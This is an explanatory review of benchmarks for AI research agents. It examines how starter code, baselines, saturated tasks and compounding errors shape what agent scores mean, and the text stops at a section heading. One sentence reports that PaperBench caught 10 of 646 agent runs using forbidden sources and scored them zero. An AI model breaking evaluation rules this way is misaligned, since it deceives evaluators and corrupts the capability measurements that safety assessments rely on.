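# Starter Code and Saturated Tasks in Benchmarks of AI Research Agents

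## What do benchmarks of research agents measure, and what is starter code?

Benchmarks of AI research agents are collections of machine learning problems that an AI system works on by itself. The system, called a research agent, writes code, trains models, looks at the results and tries again. When its time runs out, a script or a judge scores what it has produced. People want these scores for assessing safety as well as for ranking products. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) proposes its benchmark as a measure of model autonomy for the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, where evidence that AI can do AI research would matter a good deal.

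The meaning of a score depends on whether the agent begins with starter code, a working solution that it can read and improve, or with an empty folder. It also depends on how much room the problem leaves for improvement. The benchmark's designer chooses both. An agent that raises the score of an existing good program by one percentage point may well finish with the same score as an agent that wrote an equally good program from scratch, even though the two did quite different work.

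### The agent, the data and the score

*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model plus a scaffold. The model produces text, including code, and the scaffold is the program around it that decides how to search for, test and revise solutions. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which the scaffold shows the model the current state of the work, runs any command in the model's reply, adds the output to the record and repeats. A score measures the model and scaffold together. In *PostTrainBench*'s tests, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored about 20% in OpenAI's own scaffold and 7.7% in an open-source one.

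Researchers divide the data for a machine learning problem into training, validation and test data. A model learns from the training data. Validation data are kept out of training so that whoever is building the model can use them to compare versions. Test data are used for the final score. The separation matters because anyone who tries a hundred versions and keeps the one that does best on some set of examples has partly fitted the choice to those examples. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) enforces the separation strictly. The agent sees only validation results while it works, and the benchmark's software then runs the best version once on test data the agent has never seen. *1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) is less strict, scoring three of its seven tasks on test data and the other four on validation data.

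The metric is the rule that turns a model's output into a number, such as accuracy, the share of correct answers. To get a score, an agent has to end its run with a valid submission, an output that the grader can score. Many runs fail at this point, for reasons as simple as a missing file. Because the same agent can do well on one run and badly on the next, researchers repeat each task several times and call the repeated runs seeds. Lupidi and colleagues used at least ten seeds per task, Kampa and colleagues used five, and Zou and colleagues used three.

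### One task as the agent receives it

AIRS-Bench has 20 tasks. One of them uses SVAMP, a set of short arithmetic word problems. A typical problem describes a collection of 87 oranges and 290 bananas, puts the bananas into 2 groups and the oranges into 93, and asks for the size of each group of bananas. (The answer is 145, and the oranges are there to confuse.)

The agent receives a written description in three parts. The first states the goal, which is to build a model that reads such problems and predicts the numerical answer. The second describes the data. Each training example contains the story, the question, the equation that solves it, the answer and the type of arithmetic involved, and the test examples omit the last three. The third explains the scoring and includes the entire evaluation script, so the agent knows exactly how its work will be graded.

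The agent must produce a file named submission.csv with one column, headed "Answer", and 300 rows, one for each test problem in the original order. The script loads the true answers from a folder that the agent cannot open, compares them with the predictions row by row and reports the accuracy. If the file has 299 rows, the script stops with an error and the run gets no score.

An agent has 24 hours, one H200 (a powerful Nvidia processor for training models) and a local store of 193 pretrained models, none of them a frontier system. It has to write code that trains and validates a model, rather than have its own language model answer the 300 puzzles directly. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) notes of the same benchmark that the agent may also write code that reports a validation score and use that score to guide its search. SVAMP comes without a validation set, so the agent has to hold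 back some of the training data.

Three things stay out of its sight:

- the true answers to the test problems;
- the published best, meaning the best result that the benchmark's makers found in the literature, which for SVAMP is an accuracy of 0.942;
- the method behind that result, which was GPT-4 with a special prompting template.

So the agent does not know what score it has to beat, or how anyone reached it. (The figure itself deserves a second look. No whole number of correct answers out of 300 comes to 94.2%: 282 gives 94.0% and 283 gives 94.3%. It probably comes from a different number of test problems, or from an average over several runs.)

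The folder also contains no program that solves word problems, even badly. The general prompt in one of the two scaffolds that Lupidi and colleagues used advises agents to start from the baseline script "if available", but this task has none.

### Four things that people call a baseline

The word "baseline" causes a lot of confusion in this field because it can refer to at least four things, only one of which is starter code.

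The benchmark of Kampa and colleagues includes starter code, a baseline score and evaluation code. In its image classification task, the agent has to sort small pictures into 200 classes. The starter code is a file, train.py, that defines a simple neural network and trains it. It runs without changes, and the agent's job is to produce something better. Kampa and colleagues ran the file themselves and got an accuracy of 0.343. They use this baseline score to grade improvement, so an agent reaching 0.686 would count as 100% better. The evaluation code is a separate file, prepare.py, which loads the data and computes the metric, and which the agent is not allowed to change. Evaluation code specifies what counts as success and what form the output must take, but it contains no method for succeeding.

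A baseline score doesn't have to come from starter code, and papers use the term for very different levels of performance. Rank and colleagues use "baseline" for the scores of official models built by expert engineers at companies such as Google. Their agents try to match these scores without seeing how the companies trained the models. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *MLE-bench*, take "human baselines" from the public leaderboards of Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. Lupidi and colleagues, in their chart captions, use "baseline score" for the score of the worst run that any agent produced on a task.

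The remaining item is a reference solution, which is hidden from the agent, so even excellent reference code gives the agent no help. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 461 tasks built from published papers. For each task, graders compare the agent's work with a correct experimental design, the necessary code changes and the right conclusion. *ResearchClawBench* (Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, 2026) hides an entire published paper and awards 50 points for matching it, so an agent that does better than the paper can score higher.

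*The FrontierOR Challenge* (2026), a competition in designing algorithms, distinguishes starter code from baselines. Its "starter code" is an example agent given to human entrants. The organisers run that agent with several language models and call the resulting programs "baseline solutions", which have "baseline scores" on the leaderboard.

Even specialists can easily get confused about whether a benchmark provides a baseline solution. Lupidi and colleagues compare AIRS-Bench with 14 other benchmarks in a table, with one column recording whether the agent works without a baseline solution. They list MLGym, a set of 13 tasks, as providing none, yet *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) describes success on MLGym as beating "the provided baseline". They list PostTrainBench as providing one, but Rank and colleagues write that they provide "no starter code". The task files are a better guide to what an agent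 started with than a table like this.

### How much help an agent can get

Starter code is also only one kind of help. Existing benchmarks cover a wide range:

- The task and its data, with no solution. Each of the 75 competitions in MLE-bench comes, according to *AutoMLGen* (2025), with the original problem description, data in a rebuilt training and test split, grading code and human scores for comparison. AIRS-Bench also belongs here, though its store of pretrained models adds something.
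- A paper that describes the method. In PaperBench the agent reads a machine learning paper, with some clarifications from its authors, and has to write all the code to reproduce the results. It may not look at the authors' own code. Starace and colleagues caught 10 of 646 runs using forbidden sources and gave them zero.
- A pretrained model. In PostTrainBench the agent receives a language model that has had only its basic training, and has ten hours to raise its score on a particular test. It has to find its own training data and write its own training program.
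- A repository with some functions removed. Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025), in *From Reproduction to Replication*, give the agent a paper and its published code, but blank out between one and five essential functions. The agent fills the gaps and runs the experiment, and passes if its numbers fall within 5% of those from the original code.
- A simple working solution, as in the seven tasks of Kampa and colleagues.
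- A strong published codebase. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, draw on a public contest to train a small language model in the shortest time. The agent starts from the training script of one record holder and tries to reproduce the next record, with or without hints about how the next winner did it.

The tasks don't necessarily get easier as the list goes on. A detailed paper can help an agent more than a crude script, and an agent may have several kinds of help. Agents in PostTrainBench, for example, have no starter code but can search the web, where code for training language models is not hard to find. The tasks also have different goals. Reproducing a world record from the previous one may be much harder than beating a weak neural network, even though the agent starts with far better code.

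### Headroom, ceilings and floors

Good starter code reliably brings the agent closer to the best achievable score, which leaves less room for improvement.

Headroom is the difference between a given result and the best score reachable in practice. On SVAMP, the best published score is 0.942 and the optimum, the highest score the metric allows, is 1.0, so the headroom above the published best is at most 0.058, or about 17 of the 300 problems. If 6 of the 300 official answers were wrong, a perfect solver would score 0.98, and the headroom would shrink to 0.038. Researchers call a task saturated when the best known results are already close to the best reachable score.

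A ceiling effect is the loss of information when results crowd near the top of the scale. Suppose that two agents both answer all 300 SVAMP problems correctly, but that on harder problems one would get 90% right and the other 50%. Both score 1.0 on the benchmark because none of its problems are hard enough to show the difference between them.

The same thing can happen at the bottom of the scale, where it is called a floor effect. In EXP-Bench, Kon and colleagues tested seven combinations of scaffold and model. Their strictest measure was how often an agent got the design, code and conclusion all right in an experiment that also ran. Five of the seven combinations scored 0.0%, even though one of those five had met 20.6% of the criteria for a sound experimental design and another had met 0.1%.

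## Why give an agent no starter solution?

Lupidi and colleagues give two reasons for leaving starter code out of AIRS-Bench, both in their survey of earlier benchmarks. Without a starter solution, agents "must navigate a longer reasoning horizon to make progress independently". Its absence also serves "to ensure unbiased evaluation and promote original research". Neither passage says what bias or original research means, so anyone who wants to test the argument has to fill it in first. It probably goes something like this:

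1. Research includes choosing a first approach to a problem.
2. Starter code makes that choice for the agent.
3. A score earned from starter code therefore reflects only local improvement, meaning changes to an approach that somebody else chose.
4. Taking the code away puts the missing part of research back into the test.

The SVAMP word problems show why someone might believe this. Since the training examples include equations as well as answers, an agent with an empty folder has to decide whether its model should predict the number directly, or predict the equation and have ordinary code do the arithmetic. An agent given a starter script that predicts the number could spend all 24 hours tuning that script and never think about equations.

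### Do researchers start from nothing?

Choosing a first approach is part of research, but researchers seldom do it without existing code. Zou and colleagues, in a version of FML-bench from the same month as AIRS-Bench, build their tasks on well-known research repositories because that is how researchers usually investigate new ideas. People who use agents for research often start from existing code too. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a system that starts from a published paper and its code. In *Project Auto-World* (2026), researchers wanted an agent to find problems that a neural network would fail on. They cut their codebase to a minimum to keep irrelevant material out of the agent's context, then had the agent edit a single program.

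A working researcher's first choice is often which existing program to build on. Starter code removes that choice. An empty folder doesn't fully restore it, because the agent has to write a program from memory or search for one.

It is also unclear how much the choice of approach holds agents back. *MLRC-BENCH* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on seven competition problems from machine learning conferences, scoring the supplied baseline as 0 and the best human entry as 100. An agent built on GPT-4o averaged 5.4 when it had to find its own ideas and 3.5 when it was given ideas from leading papers and top competitors' reports. If finding an approach had been the main obstacle, those ideas should have helped. However, GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one might make much better use of the same ideas.

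### Does starter code anchor an agent?

An agent is anchored if it stays close to its starter code even when a different approach would score higher. The argument for withholding starter code depends heavily on agents behaving this way.

The clearest evidence that agents copy what they see comes from ordinary software work. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked four coding agents to add features to a small web application. Each feature had two equally correct implementations, such as returning an ID as a number or as a string. With no relevant examples in the application, all four agents preferred the same implementation of each feature. When the existing code consistently used the other implementation, they followed the code in 359 of 360 trials.

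The effect is about as strong as an experimental effect can be, but it's weaker evidence about research than it looks. The prompt told the agents to follow the conventions of the existing code, so they were partly doing what they were told. Their choice of implementation also didn't affect whether the tests passed. A research agent, however, sees validation scores, from which it can learn that another approach works better.

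The habit was also easy to break. Zhu and colleagues tested two of the agents again, this time with the wrong implementation in every existing file. Without guidance, the agents never switched to the right one. When given a written rule to prefer the new implementation over existing code, they produced a working version of it in 59 of 60 trials. If research agents respond the same way, a benchmark could supply starter code with a note that the agent is free to discard it, and much of the anchoring might disappear.

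Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design*, studied a task closer to research, the design of optimization algorithms. They traced how much each part of a prompt contributed to the code that six open models wrote. The example code had the most influence per word in three of the models, and the instruction either to refine that code or to create something new had the most in the other three. The example's score, which should indicate whether the example is worth keeping, had very little influence. When Huang and colleagues started runs from different example algorithms and asked the models only to refine them, the runs took clearly different paths.

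So example code does narrow the search, but that isn't necessarily bad. Huang and colleagues later built a method that starts from a strong published algorithm and adds another every ten rounds. It had the best average rank in five of six comparisons with rival methods, which started from a simple random search. An agent that searches only a good region can easily outperform one that searches more widely. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) reports that a strong starting program restricted exploration on a cloud-scheduling problem, while a weak one left the search stuck on a database problem.

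*JANUS* (2026) tries to measure dependence on existing solutions directly. For each program that an agent submits, it computes

q = Σ sᵢβᵢ / Σ sᵢ,

where βᵢ is the score of human-designed baseline i and sᵢ is the similarity between the baseline's code and the agent's. A high q means that the program resembles the better baselines more than the worse ones. Scores rose with q more steeply for rival agents than for JANUS, the agent that the paper proposes, and the paper takes this as a sign that JANUS relies less on imitation. The measure has a flaw, however. If every similarity falls by half, q stays the same, so a near copy and a program with only a faint resemblance can get the same value. Good programs may also look alike simply because they solve the same problem well.

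Psychologists have found a similar effect in people, which may be partly why anchoring sounds so plausible. Jansson and Smith (1991) gave designers an example before they began work and found that its features, including flaws, turned up in their designs. *FocusGen* (2026) notes that this "design fixation" affects novices and experts alike. According to *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), product developers who first see existing products come up with fewer and less novel ideas. This is only an analogy, because an agent can test hundreds of programs in a day, while most participants in design experiments never find out how well their sketches would have worked.

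### The agent's own first draft

Even if starter code anchors agents, withholding it would help only if they explored more widely without it, and there are good reasons to doubt that they would.

The scaffold in AIRS-Bench called Greedy works through three operations. Draft writes some initial solutions, Debug repairs a broken one, and Improve tries to raise the score of a working one. Once the drafts exist, nearly everything the agent does is a change to an existing program, just as it would be if somebody had supplied one. Much of the score comes from this later work. On a scale where 0 is the worst run and 1 is the published best, Lupidi and colleagues report an average of 0.16 for the model gpt-oss-120b with Draft alone and 0.40 with all three operations. (Some of that difference comes from repairs that rescued failed runs.)

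*Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) studied much longer agent runs that started from an empty workspace. On one programming problem, eight runs of the same agent levelled off at scores between 68.3 and 100.0, and more computing time did not close the gaps. Cai and colleagues then had a language model judge which programs took similar approaches, and used its judgments to map the programs. The programs fell into five clusters, which they call "idea basins". Most runs settled in one cluster early and stayed there, so the agents had anchored themselves even without starter code.

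Besides the starter code, agents' chat history also kept them from trying different approaches. Cai and colleagues cleared an agent's chat history from time to time but kept all its files. Across 11 tasks, this alone raised the average normalized score from 0.45 to 0.55. When they also started several fresh copies at each reset and kept the best, the score reached 0.71. On a shape-packing task, one of four fresh copies switched to a very different approach in its first submission, while the other three, with the same files and blank history, stayed with the existing approach.

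Other work on repeated editing by language models suggests the same thing. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) had a model modify small programs 300 times in a row. The typical sequence passed through only about ten distinct program structures, and the size of the starting program made little difference. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) found that structural changes tend to come early in a run. On mathematics problems, automatically tuning the numerical settings of a program from the middle of a run could often match or beat the run's final result.

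Starter code does not always limit an agent to local improvement. One problem in *Let the Barbarians In* is to spread the work of a large AI model evenly across processors. The starting program, DeepSeek's published code, places items one at a time and takes 693 milliseconds. The search ended with a new algorithm that deals the items out in a zigzag pattern and takes 1.51 milliseconds, about 13 times faster than a private version from a frontier lab.

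It therefore seems wrong to blame starter code for local improvement, because agents do a great deal of it wherever they start. But without starter code, the agent itself chooses the approach it goes on to refine. If it spends 20 hours refining a bad idea of its own, it is fair for its score to suffer. This is an advantage of withholding the code, though a smaller one than the argument claims.

### What "horizon" means

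The other reason for withholding code was the "longer reasoning horizon". In the table where Lupidi and colleagues compare benchmarks, horizon means the time that an agent gets: under an hour is short, 1 to 12 hours is medium, and more than 12 is long. Starter code has no effect on this. AIRS-Bench allows 24 hours per run, and its horizon would still be long if every task came with a finished program. The table itself shows how loosely the two are connected. It rates Auto-Bench, a set of graph discovery problems with no baseline solution, as short. It rates the speedrunning benchmark of Zhao and colleagues as long, although agents there begin with a record holder's training script. (The table also marks that benchmark as giving no baseline, which is hard to square with the script.)

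The argument must have some other meaning in mind. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, list five things that people mean by a long horizon:

- the minimum number of useful actions that the task requires;
- the number of milestones that someone could check separately;
- the depth of the chain in which each stage depends on earlier ones;
- the duration of the run;
- the amount of earlier history that the model can see.

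The amount of work in a task and the dependence between its parts often increase together, but they don't have to. Renaming a hundred unrelated variables is a lot of work, but the changes hardly depend on each other. Changing a database's structure, then the storage code, interface and client program that rely on it, has only four stages, but each builds on the last.

Withholding starter code mainly adds milestones and lengthens the chain of steps that depend on one another. In the SVAMP task, the agent has to load the data, set some aside for validation, train a model and write 300 answers in the right format. A mistake in any of these steps can spoil the later ones. But most of the steps are routine for current models, and the agent has to do the hardest one, thinking of a better method, with or without starter code.

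Counting the steps would help, but benchmarks count them differently. On FML-bench, Zou and colleagues count one step each time the agent runs the validation command, however much planning came before, so a 100-step run could involve thousands of smaller decisions.

### How small errors add up

Extra steps matter even when each of them is easy, because small chances of failure multiply. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, then it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. This assumes that p stays constant, that the steps are independent and that the agent can't repair a mistake. Take two agents, one that gets 97% of steps right and one that gets 99% right:

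| Steps | Agent at 97% | Agent at 99% | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73.7% | 90.4% | 16.7 |
| 40 | 29.6% | 66.9% | 37.3 |
| 200 | 0.2% | 13.4% | 13.2 |

Both agents usually succeed on the short task. The gap between their success rates is clear at 40 steps and largest at about 54. By 200 steps both usually fail. With ten runs each at that length, there is a 23% chance that neither agent finishes even once, in which case the benchmark would rank them as equals.

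Whether withholding starter code helps to separate agents therefore depends on the length of the task. If starter code would cut a 40-step task to 10 steps, withholding it more than doubles the gap between agents, from 16.7 points to 37.3. But if starter code would cut a 200-step task to 40 steps, withholding it reduces the gap from 37.3 points to 13.2.

The assumptions are strong, and Peng and colleagues treat the formula as a null model, a simple prediction to compare with real results. The least realistic assumption is probably that agents never repair a failed step. If both agents noticed and fixed 80% of their failed steps, their failure rates would drop from 3% and 1% per step to 0.6% and 0.2%. They would then complete 200 steps 30% and 67% of the time, almost exactly as often as they would complete 40 steps without repair.

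The ability to repair mistakes can even reverse the ranking. If only the 97% agent can fix its mistakes, it completes 200 steps 30% of the time, compared with 13% for the more careful agent. Long tasks may therefore reward recovering from mistakes more than avoiding them. Recovery is useful in research too, but some mistakes are harder to notice than others. A crash produces an error message, but accidentally training on validation data produces an excellent score, which can hide the mistake.

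Independence is also doubtful. Peng and colleagues cite results from ChainSWE, a benchmark in which agents fix a series of bugs in the same software. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from correct code, but only 36.5% when they worked on top of their own earlier changes. In ChainSWE's main setting, nearly half of the later failures (318 of 663) were on bugs that the same systems could fix from correct code. An agent that writes its own starting code similarly has to build on its own earlier work. Lupidi and colleagues also observe that problems with code edits and debugging build up over longer runs.

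The formula also treats each step as a pass or a failure. This is a better fit for whether an agent produces a valid submission than for how good the submission is, because a mediocre choice of model usually lowers the score without ending the run.

A low score from an empty folder could therefore mean that the agent is bad at a particular stage, that ordinary errors added up, or that its early work made its later work harder. To find out which, Peng and colleagues suggest testing the agent on each stage separately, starting from a correct version of the earlier work, and multiplying the success rates. An agent that completes each of four stages 80% of the time should complete all four about 41% of the time. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, something beyond ordinary error is probably going wrong. The test requires someone to supply working code at each stage, so it can't be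 used with a benchmark that always starts the agent from nothing.

### The case for supplying code

Supplying code gives every agent the same start. Zou and colleagues provide an initial codebase, its validation results and a list of files that the agent may edit, while the benchmark's software handles editing and running experiments. If one agent then does better than another, the reason is more likely to be its research strategy than its skill at getting a data loader to work. In the February version of their paper, they criticize benchmarks without baseline code for introducing "coding barriers that can obscure academic merit", because an engineering mistake can make a sound idea fail.

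Lupidi and colleagues withhold code to make the evaluation unbiased, and Zou and colleagues supply it for much the same reason. Both have a point, because starter code favours agents that are good at working within somebody else's design, while an empty folder favours agents that are good at writing complete programs. No starting point is neutral, so calling an evaluation "unbiased" only makes sense once its designer has said which ability the score is meant to measure.

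Comparisons with people are also easier to interpret when everyone starts from the same code. RE-Bench, which includes 71 human attempts, supplies a starting solution, and the competitions in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark came with official starter kits. Their benchmark sets the supplied baseline at 0 and the best human entry at 100, so a score shows how much of the human improvement an agent achieved from roughly the same starting point. The best agent tested closed only 9.3% of the gap. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current agents, but it shows that a task can remain hard even with starter code.

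Working starter code also saves time. Zhang and colleagues rewrote each starter kit so that a single command trains and tests a method. An agent that spends its first three hours getting a training loop to run has three fewer hours for experiments, and whoever runs the benchmark still pays for the processor. Getting things to run is a large part of research, but when a benchmark combines set-up and method design in one score, it is hard to tell which of them an agent is bad at.

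Supplying code also gives a cleaner test of an agent's ability to improve known methods, which is worth measuring in itself because much research consists of such improvements. The baseline must be good enough to be worth improving but still leave room for improvement. Zou and colleagues chose classic methods that fall well short of the theoretical optimum, and required each to train and evaluate within two hours.

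These benchmarks restrict agents partly through rules about editing. Zhang and colleagues let agents change only the folder that contains the method, so an agent can't reorganize the data pipeline even if it would otherwise depart from the starter code. A designer could supply the same code but protect only the evaluation scripts and test data.

AIRS-Bench does not measure whether an agent's research is original. Its three measures are the rate of valid submissions, the normalized score and a rating based on head-to-head comparisons, and an agent that reproduces a textbook method from memory gets full credit on all of them. Zou and colleagues, who supply starter code, have a related measure. They convert each version of an agent's program into a list of numbers that represents its structure, then calculate the versions' average distance from their common centre. Agents whose versions were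 more spread out tended to improve more on several of the tasks. Spread gives some idea of how widely an agent searched, but it doesn't measure originality or show how far the agent moved from the code it was given.

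## What changes when agents are given more or less code?

The most direct way to measure the effect of starter code is to give the same agents the same tasks with different amounts of it. In machine learning research, Kim and colleagues come closest to this by removing one to five functions from the code of published papers.

### Removing functions from working code

The benchmark uses 85 functions, averaging 26 lines each, from the code of four papers. Kim and colleagues replaced the body of each missing function with a command that raises an error, so the experiment crashes until the agent rewrites the function. They also deleted the numerical results from the papers so agents couldn't copy them. To pass, an agent has to match, within 5%, the results of every experiment that relies on a missing function. This averages about six experiments when one function is missing and nearly nine when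 two are. The agent gets at most 50 actions, 30 minutes and a dollar's worth of model use.

Pass rates fell steeply when a second function went missing:

| Model | One function missing | Two functions missing | Square of the first column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 9.6% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 8.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.1% | 2.1% | 7.3% |

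With five functions missing, most of the models passed almost nothing. Kim and colleagues call the drop "precipitous" and argue that it shows the work gets much harder as agents come closer to writing all the code themselves.

However, the formula pⁿ predicts most of the drop, where p is the pass rate with one function missing and n is the number of missing functions. If an agent writes one function correctly 36.5% of the time, and the second is equally hard and independent of the first, it should write both correctly 13.3% of the time. This rule accounts for between 79% and 98% of the drop, depending on the model. Only GPT-4o-mini did clearly worse than predicted, and that result rests on 2 passes in 94 problems. So combining two functions seems to add little difficulty beyond that of writing each one. The rule also predicts a pass rate of 0.6% for the best model with five functions missing,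 which would be hard to distinguish from zero in a test of 100 problems.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their pass rates are now history, but the same arithmetic applies to better models.

The remaining code also contained a lot of information about how the original researchers solved the problem. With one function missing, GPT-4o passed 35.3% of problems when it could read the paper and 34.1% when it couldn't, because it could often work out the missing function from the code around it. With four functions missing and no paper, it failed every problem. In another test, an agent that retrieved none of the surrounding code passed 13.9% of the time, compared with 36.1% for one that could see all of it.

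Being able to respond to errors also helped. Kim and colleagues compared agents that chose their own next action with a fixed routine that looked up relevant passages, wrote the function and ran the experiment. GPT-4o passed 8.3% of problems with the fixed routine and 35.3% when it could choose its actions. For o3-mini, the rates were 27.8% and 33.3%, which fit a set of 36 problems and would mean a difference of only two problems. The agents' first attempts crashed 69.4% of the time, so an agent that couldn't debug its code was unlikely to pass.

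This experiment varies how much code an agent has to write but not the choice of approach, because the file structure, the data processing and the names of the missing functions all stay in place. An agent that used a better method would fail, since its results would differ from the published ones by more than 5%. The experiment is good evidence that missing code makes a task harder, but it doesn't test whether missing code makes agents more original.

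### Starting from somebody else's record

In the speedrunning benchmark, Zhao and colleagues always supply a record holder's script and vary the hints instead. The human contest behind the benchmark's 19 tasks cut the training time from 45 minutes to under 3 minutes in about a year. The score is the fraction of the human speedup to the next record that the agent recovers,

FSR = (t₁ − t′) / (t₁ − t₂),

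where t₁ is the training time of the supplied script, t₂ is that of the next record and t′ is the agent's. If the supplied script takes 10 minutes and the next record takes 8, an agent that gets down to 9 minutes scores 0.5.

Without hints, none of the agents tested in 2025 recovered more than 20% of the speedup on average. When o3-mini received pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-English) for the next record's changes, it recovered about 40%, and its best result with all three kinds of hint was 46%. DeepSeek-R1, however, generally did worse with a single hint than with none, probably because it tried complicated changes and introduced bugs. One record relied on a software module that was perhaps too new for the models to know, but scores on that record went down when Zhao and colleagues gave the models material explaining how to use the module.

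Every agent in these tests had starter code, so the tests can't measure how much the code itself helped. A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to measuring this. Zhao and colleagues had o3-mini attempt the records in sequence with all the hints, but made it build each time on its own previous script. It recovered about 60% of the first speedup. On the second task it recovered about 20%, compared with about 60% when it started from the true record, and on the third it recovered nothing.

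So with the same agent, hints and target, the quality of the starting code mattered a great deal. Part of the decline occurs because an agent that has recovered only 60% of one speedup starts the next task behind the record, and has to make up the lost time before it can score at all. The experiment covers one model and a handful of records, so the exact percentages don't deserve much weight.

### Working baselines, strong and weak

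Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) built the five tasks in *ResearchGym* from papers that won recognition at machine learning conferences in 2025. They removed each paper's new method from its code and kept everything else, including the older methods used as baselines. They checked that the remaining code ran and contained no trace of the missing method. The agent must invent a method that beats the strongest baseline.

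An agent built on GPT-5 did so in 1 of 15 runs. With so few runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 32%. The range is probably wider, since the runs cover only five tasks.

Even the single success was mixed. The task, explaining the predictions of a time-series model, has two main measures. On the first, the agent scored 0.589 against the baseline's 0.448, an improvement of 31%. On the second, it scored 0.525 against 0.573, which is 8% worse. Garikaparthi and colleagues report the average of these two changes, an improvement of 11.5%. The agent also beat the paper's own method on the first measure and lost to it on the second.

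Agents given a working baseline often finished far below it. On a task about learning new categories without forgetting old ones, the supplied baseline had an accuracy of 86.75%, while the three GPT-5 runs averaged 30.75%. Copying the baseline would have scored much better, but the agent was supposed to submit its own method, and its methods often broke. Starter code therefore doesn't guarantee a minimum score unless the rules let an agent submit it unchanged.

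Giving the best GPT-5 run on each task another 12 hours and $10 of model use didn't help. Garikaparthi and colleagues also tried two commercial coding agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex. Neither agent beat the baseline on the main part of any task, though Claude Code nearly matched it on the forgetting task. All these models are from 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

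FML-bench also supplies working code, but its results look very different. In the May 2026 version, Zou and colleagues ran six agents three times on each of 18 tasks, all using GPT-5.4. In 104 of the 108 agent-task pairs, at least one of the three runs beat the supplied baseline.

The large difference may be due partly to the newer model and to FML-bench's own software, which edits the code and runs the experiments. But the strength of the baselines is probably a big part of it. FML-bench starts from established methods with plenty of room for improvement, while ResearchGym starts from the strongest earlier method reported in the paper behind each task. On the forgetting task, the award-winning method raised accuracy from 86.75% to 88.01%, so an agent could gain little more than one percentage point unless it outperformed the paper's method.

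"With starter code" can therefore describe two very different tests. Almost every agent improves somewhat on a weak baseline, but most fail to improve on a strong one. Neither result is much evidence of how starter code itself affects agents.

### Tuning settings or proposing methods

If starter code confines agents to local improvement, agents that have it should mostly adjust what they were given. *MLGym* (Nathani, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in its abstract. Frontier models could improve on the given baselines, "usually by finding better hyperparameters", which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. The models did not come up with new algorithms, architectures or substantial improvements.

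This finding, too, is about older models, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, and it doesn't show why they tuned hyperparameters. They might have done so because they were given a baseline, or because tuning was the only kind of research they were good at. Distinguishing these explanations would require running the same models on the same tasks without the baselines.

Garikaparthi and colleagues found that their agents proposed methods with impressive names, but the methods for any one task were nearly all alike. In each of the more than 20 runs the researchers examined for the forgetting task, the agent combined small trainable additions to the model with a penalty for changing the parameters that mattered most for earlier categories. The researchers think that the agents settled on one idea early, often influenced by the baselines they could see, and then made small changes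 to it.

Anchoring could explain this, but so could a model's own habits. Cai and colleagues saw agents settle into a few "idea basins" even when they started from an empty workspace, with no baseline to anchor them. The combination that the GPT-5 agents kept choosing is also familiar in research on forgetting, so they might well have chosen it without a baseline.

Garikaparthi and colleagues also told the agent the central idea of the missing method, without giving it any code. This should have helped a lot if agents failed mainly because they couldn't think of good approaches, but the results were mixed. On a task about splitting scientific text into pieces for a language model, the run with the hint reached 83% of the published method's score, compared with 49% for the best run without it. On the forgetting task, the hint made no clear difference. On a reinforcement learning task, where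 a model learns by trial and error, the agent understood the hint and planned accordingly, but its component for generating extra training data never produced any, and the run reached only 2% of the published method's score.

Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that carrying out ideas was a bigger obstacle for agents than coming up with them. The failures support this, but the test seems to have used only one hinted run per task, and scores varied enormously between ordinary runs. The conclusion also fits an older MLRC-BENCH result, in which an agent built on GPT-4o gained nothing from being given good ideas. If the conclusion still holds for current models, removing starter code would mostly add to the part of research that agents find hardest, getting things to work.

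Moving further from the starter code might still help, but the evidence is weak. Zou and colleagues measured the furthest each agent's program got from the starter code, using the same numerical representation of programs as for spread. Across 324 runs, the rank correlation between this distance and the final improvement was 0.115, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The p-value, which is the chance of seeing a correlation at least this strong if there were no real relationship, was 0.039. Zou and colleagues tested twelve measures of behaviour, so one p-value this low would not be surprising even if none of the measures were related to improvement.

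They found no significant link between improvement and the number of distinct solution families an agent tried. Nor was improvement significantly linked to how widely an agent's versions were spread (0.094), though that link had looked promising on several tasks in February. Neither spread nor distance measures originality, since an agent can restructure a whole codebase without changing the method.

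The value of local improvement depends on the task. Autoresearch, one of the six agents, relies on it entirely. It makes a change and keeps it only if the validation score goes up. Its average improvement was 0.192, almost the same as the most elaborate agent's 0.193. (Improvement is measured as a share of the metric's full range, so 0.19 is equivalent to 19 percentage points of accuracy.) Autoresearch ranked first on tasks where small changes often helped, but sixth on tasks where they rarely did. Zou and colleagues then built an agent that works the same way until it stops making progress, then explores several alternatives at once. It averaged 0.208.

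In MLRC-BENCH, Zhang and colleagues had a language model judge how innovative the agents' methods were, but its judgments did not match how well the methods performed. The model's judgments may have been wrong, or innovative methods may have worked no better than others.

### Building on earlier solutions

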